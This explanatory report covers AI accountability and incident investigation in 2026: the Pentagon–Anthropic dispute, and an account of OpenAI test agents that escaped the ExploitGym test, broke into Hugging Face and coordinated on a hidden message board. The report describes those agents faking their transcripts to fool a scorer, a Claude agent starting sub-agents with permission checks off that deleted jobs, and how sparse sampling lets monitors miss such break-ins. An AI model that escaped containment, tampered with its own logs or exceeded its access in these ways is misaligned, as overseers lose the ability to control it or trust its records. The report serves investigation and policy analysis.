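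The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation affected Palantir's use of Claude in its military platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Anthropic argued that it could apply only to contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, not to their work for other customers.

In March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated in a court filing that the company could not disable Claude remotely, change its behaviour or enter military systems once the model was running there, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). In April, the company told an appeals court that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon could test models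 before deploying them. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise these limits, because the 96-page filing was an attempt to disprove the government's case that it was a risk, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

These statements are probably accurate, since a developer that could reach into a classified military network would be a serious security problem. But they don't fully address the Pentagon official's worry that a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. A model that learned in training to refuse can do so without any connection to Anthropic. Testing helps find such refusals, but testers can't try every order a commander might give in a war.

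The two designations rested on different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of them unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The judge doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating with the company immediately afterwards. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The vote was 2–1. The majority found that the department had sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic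 said it was considering further review.

By then the Pentagon may already have stopped using Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had replaced it with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models such as Nemotron, and that the people building applications chose among them. If he is right, the Pentagon depended much less on Claude than on Palantir's platform, which let it swap models. Investigators can also no longer assume that "the AI in Maven" means a particular developer's model.

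OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its own Pentagon agreement in February 2026. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep employees with security clearances involved. If this works as described, a developer can see at least some of how its models are used on a classified network. But those employees couldn't tell most of their colleagues what they saw, and OpenAI's safety software might block an operation as unexpectedly as Claude could have.

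### What the customer's oversight can replace

The military can detect and respond to some kinds of misuse better than the developer could. It knows who has permission to use the system and which operations are real, so it can spot a supply clerk who is asking about troop movements, revoke his access and prosecute him. Stolen keys are also less of a risk because outsiders can't reach the network.

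A customer can also test how a model behaves on the customer's own kind of task, and an outside test shows why that is necessary. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 picked out a primary school in Iran as a target 69–72% of the time in simulated targeting exercises run by Vals AI. That model is newer than anything the Pentagon could have used in February, so the result isn't evidence about Minab. But a customer that saw such a result before deployment would know that somebody had to check every target against recent information.

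It's also unclear whether anybody has time to do that. Sankar said that AI doesn't pick the targets and that targeting is a process. He also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent an average of four person-hours on each strike. One person planning all 1,000 in four hours spends an average of 14.4 seconds on each. Lawyers and commanders may review the targets separately, so a target may get more human attention than that. Still, "a human makes the final decision" could describe either process, and only the customer's records would show how long the human spent on each target.

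A customer that monitors its own use of a model can't see how other customers use it. If a trick that defeats Claude's safeguards is spreading among criminals, the Pentagon won't learn of it from its own logs. Anthropic might, and could warn the department. But a flaw that soldiers discover on a classified network may never be reported to the engineers who could fix it. The department could send Anthropic a declassified description, though it may not want to after spending much of 2026 defending itself against Anthropic in court.

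A check on the customer itself is the hardest thing to replace. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would matter most if the Pentagon decided that a surveillance programme was lawful and went ahead. Military lawyers would check the programme against the law and would have no reason to enforce a supplier's policy that their department had rejected. Anthropic couldn't enforce the ban either, because summarising a million Americans' messages would leave no trace outside the network.

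A congressional committee or the Pentagon's inspector general could inspect the logs from outside the chain of command, since both can have staff with security clearances. They could do so only if the Pentagon had kept the prompts and answers. A developer that can't read the logs itself could still ask in its contract that the Pentagon keep them.

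## Investigating an incident when several parties hold the records

A Pentagon inspector general could find most of a military AI system's records on one network. After a break-in on the open internet, an investigator usually has to collect records from several companies, because no single company's logs contain the full record of what happened, who or what caused it, and how far it spread. Those companies may be rivals or want to avoid blame.

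### The evidence and who has it

| Evidence | What it helps establish | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Whether somebody asked for the harm or the model strayed from its task | Customer, and the host or developer if it keeps content |
| The model's written reasoning | Why it acted, and whether it knew it was out of bounds | Host or developer (customers may get only a summary) |
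| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did | Whoever runs the agent software |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and with which safeguards on | Host and developer |
| Identity records | Whose account or key the agent used | Whoever issued the account or key |
| Network logs | Where the traffic came from and went | Each company along the route |
| The target's server logs | What the intruder reached and took | Victim |
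| Hashes, access records and separate copies | Whether anybody altered the other records | Preferably someone the intruder couldn't reach |

Investigators can't answer some questions from logs. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught it to misbehave. That would require the model and its training records, which only the developer has.

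### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Its staff tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

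Hugging Face could use this log to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. It couldn't tell which model was responsible, and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The agents were in fact OpenAI's, and had escaped from ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, which OpenAI was running without its usual safeguards.

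OpenAI had the rest of the evidence but hadn't recognised it. Its technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that somebody had taken over Artifactory, the server from which its agents fetched software packages, and took that installation offline. It resumed the tests two days later. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

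The companies realized on 20 July that their incidents were connected. While following up another alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in a storage account on a third company's platform. They told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The matching credentials alone could have been a coincidence, since they had been exposed on the internet, but coincidence was an unlikely explanation for all three matches.

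An investigator with only the victim's network logs might have accused the wrong party. The agents also broke into a container that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and did some of their work from there. They sent requests through a public testing service and a website that takes screenshots.

The public accounts were also incomplete. Hugging Face had mentioned a package server without naming it, and OpenAI did not identify it as Artifactory until 28 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI revealed at a security conference on 5 August that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

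### What METR could establish

OpenAI then let outsiders examine some of its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days' work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

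The investigators' best source was the message board. The agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, left messages in the names of folders on Artifactory. OpenAI supplied a copy containing more than 70,000 messages and files, along with transcripts of individual agents' work, including their unedited reasoning.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they checked 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those were written by agents whose transcripts the investigators had. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

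In mid-August OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. These were selected by a simpler rule, which included every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This time the investigators could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages, though the true share could be as low as about 95%, at 95% confidence. Some transcripts broke off early or had lost a stretch when the agent's container restarted, so the investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the activity. They could make this estimate only because they had two records to compare. With the first 285 transcripts alone, they would have had little idea how much they were missing.

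The fuller set was enough to establish that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and seem to have been looking more for clues about how the test was scored than for the answers.

The times of individual actions were harder to recover, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 15:00 at step 160, they would put step 130 at 14:30. This method is inaccurate when one step takes much longer than the others. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions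 so that Wijk and colleagues could test the method, and most of the estimates were quite accurate. The researchers never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

No person could have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

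OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' earlier message boards and later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreed questions didn't include whether OpenAI's safeguards or its response had been adequate. OpenAI had also encrypted the research model and withdrawn it from use. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test how the model would behave in other circumstances.

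OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, a concern for any investigator who needs an invitation, but they stand by their findings.

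### When the agent can edit its own record

Some of the agents had falsified their transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them to check whether the agents had cheated. They eventually broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carries out their commands, so a transcript would show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

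Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were obvious small tests, and the steps for setting them up were still visible. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler fakes. Even so, these agents had gone further than those in METR's earlier collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, where no agent had effectively erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs.

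The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that ran Artifactory, so the agents could have edited the messages before they were copied. The investigators think this is unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages and fail.

Both of these main sources came from OpenAI's machines. Hugging Face's log would be a useful check on them, because an agent that faked a command in its OpenAI transcript would also have had to alter that log to make the two match. For the same reason, a developer would benefit from copying each tool call, at the time it is made, to a system that its agents can't reach.

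### Three cases at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three earlier break-ins by Claude models. A letter from Rep. Casar's office gives 141,006 as the number of runs Anthropic reviewed, while thezvi writes that the models had unintended internet access in all 141,006. The letter is more likely to be right, because it was a follow-up to Anthropic's own answers to Congress.

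Anthropic had these transcripts all along but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts the sampling rate for this kind of traffic at 0.2%. Suppose 20 requests in a run would reveal a break-in, and the monitor has a 0.2% chance of picking each request. It would see at least one of them about 4% of the time. Across three such runs, the chance would be about 11%, so Anthropic was unlikely to see the evidence unless it had a reason to look.

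The break-ins took place in another company's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic could read what its models did, but the other company would know more about how that mistake happened. Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered its questions about the prompts, the models' reasoning, or how one model had tried to obtain money and how close it came to succeeding.

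Anthropic had the contractors' chats, described earlier, but no safety flags for them. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by their employers, used the models this way. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and the results are decent evidence that none of the contractors did anything dangerous, but the search relied on another classifier, which could also have missed things.

Anthropic could have found the gap much sooner if one system had counted exchanges and another had counted classifier results. The contractors averaged roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, and none of those exchanges had a classifier result, so anyone comparing the two counts would have noticed the gap within a day.

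The third case left almost nothing to examine. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident because of the deletions.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this. The cluster may have recorded which account deleted which jobs, but that record would look the same whether the deletion was a mistake or sabotage. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would need the agent's reasoning and the commands that led up to the deletion, and it had saved neither.

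### What a 30-day log would have covered

The 30-day rule for covered models applies only to customer logs, not to OpenAI's test transcripts or Anthropic's internal records. Still, the dates give some idea of what investigators would lose under such a rule.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A 30-day log would have covered the whole attack and the takeover of Artifactory that began on 26 June. But OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, 73 days before it made the link. On that day, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get online through Artifactory and accidentally left a file there. Investigators with only 30 days of logs could have described the break-in, but not how the agents had learned to leave one another messages.

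Investigations also take time. If OpenAI had deleted every transcript after 30 days, the runs from 7 July would have disappeared on 6 August and those from 13 July on 12 August, before METR's team received the fuller set on 15 August. Companies normally suspend deletion for an investigation, but they have to decide which records to save. If OpenAI had saved only the 285 transcripts that looked relevant in July, most of the evidence would have been deleted before anyone realised it was missing.

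Anthropic would have lost most of the contractors' chats. It's harder to say how much of the test runs it would have lost, because Casar's office was still asking what period they covered. The retention period makes no difference for the deleted jobs, since Anthropic had no transcript to retain.

### Reporting an incident and handing over the records

METR saw OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI agreed to it. When the law requires a company to report an incident, the company usually describes it to an authority in its own words. An authority with the power to inspect can demand the underlying records and check the company's account against them. Lawmakers have created more reporting duties than inspection powers.

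| Authority | What the company must report | Deadline | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" under SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None under SB 53 |
| California's attorney general | Nothing automatically | None | Subpoenas, and discovery in a lawsuit |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Can demand information and test the model |
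| EU data protection authorities | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Can demand data and enter premises |

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report certain safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The state can fine a company that fails to report, but the law doesn't give the office a right to read transcripts.

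The Hugging Face break-in may not qualify. Two of the law's four categories require death or injury. Another requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Faked transcripts come close to fitting this category, but the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than their developer, and OpenAI could argue that small tests of the trick didn't make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so the state didn't need a report to learn of it. The definition will matter more when an incident has no outside victim who could make it public.

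A lawsuit can give California's attorney general access to records that SB 53 does not. In a case about the Hugging Face break-in, the state's lawyers could demand documents and question employees under oath, and OpenAI's agreement with METR wouldn't limit them. They could ask for the May transcripts and the June messages in which staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

OpenAI could object that a request was too broad or would expose trade secrets. It might also claim legal privilege for some of the analysis, since outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped its lawyers. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. Raw logs that existed before the lawyers became involved are even harder to withhold. Discovery is slow, and courts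 often keep sensitive material confidential, so the public may learn little before a trial or settlement.

Casar's office had no comparable power. An individual member of Congress can write letters, but needs a committee's subpoena to force an answer.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, adds deadlines. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows, or has good reason to think, that its model was involved. For OpenAI, the five days would have started around 20 July.

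The AI Office can demand any information it needs to check compliance, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. Its power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, after the break-in but before METR finished. The Act mostly excludes research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, so the AI Office has a stronger claim to records about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the research model that did most of the damage. The AI Office could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents were operating in such conditions once they were on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI would answer that it never meant to test anything there. No court has ruled on this question.

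### Victim, host and developer in different countries

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had its own incident in July, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access. In ten of the runs, the models took unauthorised action against real targets. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts 17 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report in mid-August, so the institute knew more than Anthropic did about what Mythos 5 had done.

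Everyone in that case had reasons to cooperate. Suppose instead that an American developer's test agents break into the Frankfurt bank through a hacked server in Tokyo, and the developer doesn't notice. The bank has to tell its financial regulator about a major incident within a day of discovering it. It can report only what the intruder touched and that the traffic came from Tokyo.

German police would ask Japan for the server's logs, which might identify the developer's network. Then they would ask the United States for the developer's transcripts. Each formal request can take months, and the police can't make the second until they have the answer to the first. If the Japanese host deletes its connection logs after 30 days, the police may be unable to identify the developer, even if the developer keeps complete transcripts for years.

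Under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that all three countries have joined, Germany can ask Japan to have the logs preserved for at least 60 days while Germany prepares its formal request, as long as the Japanese host hasn't already deleted them. If Japan finds that the traffic came through a provider in another country, it should promptly tell Germany enough to identify that provider. German police could then ask the United States to preserve the transcripts too, without waiting for the rest of the Japanese logs.

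The EU's new direct orders to service providers, described earlier, probably wouldn't replace the American request. They cover data that a company holds because it provides a service in the EU, and an internal test isn't such a service. If the developer sells models in Europe, the AI Office could write to it directly, but only to enforce the AI Act, not to gather evidence for the bank's damages claim.

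The bank's quickest option may be to send the stolen credentials and the intruder's hostnames to the big AI developers and ask whether they recognise any of them. This worked in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face took a day to find their match without a treaty or a court order. A developer that found a match would have to decide whether to tell the bank.
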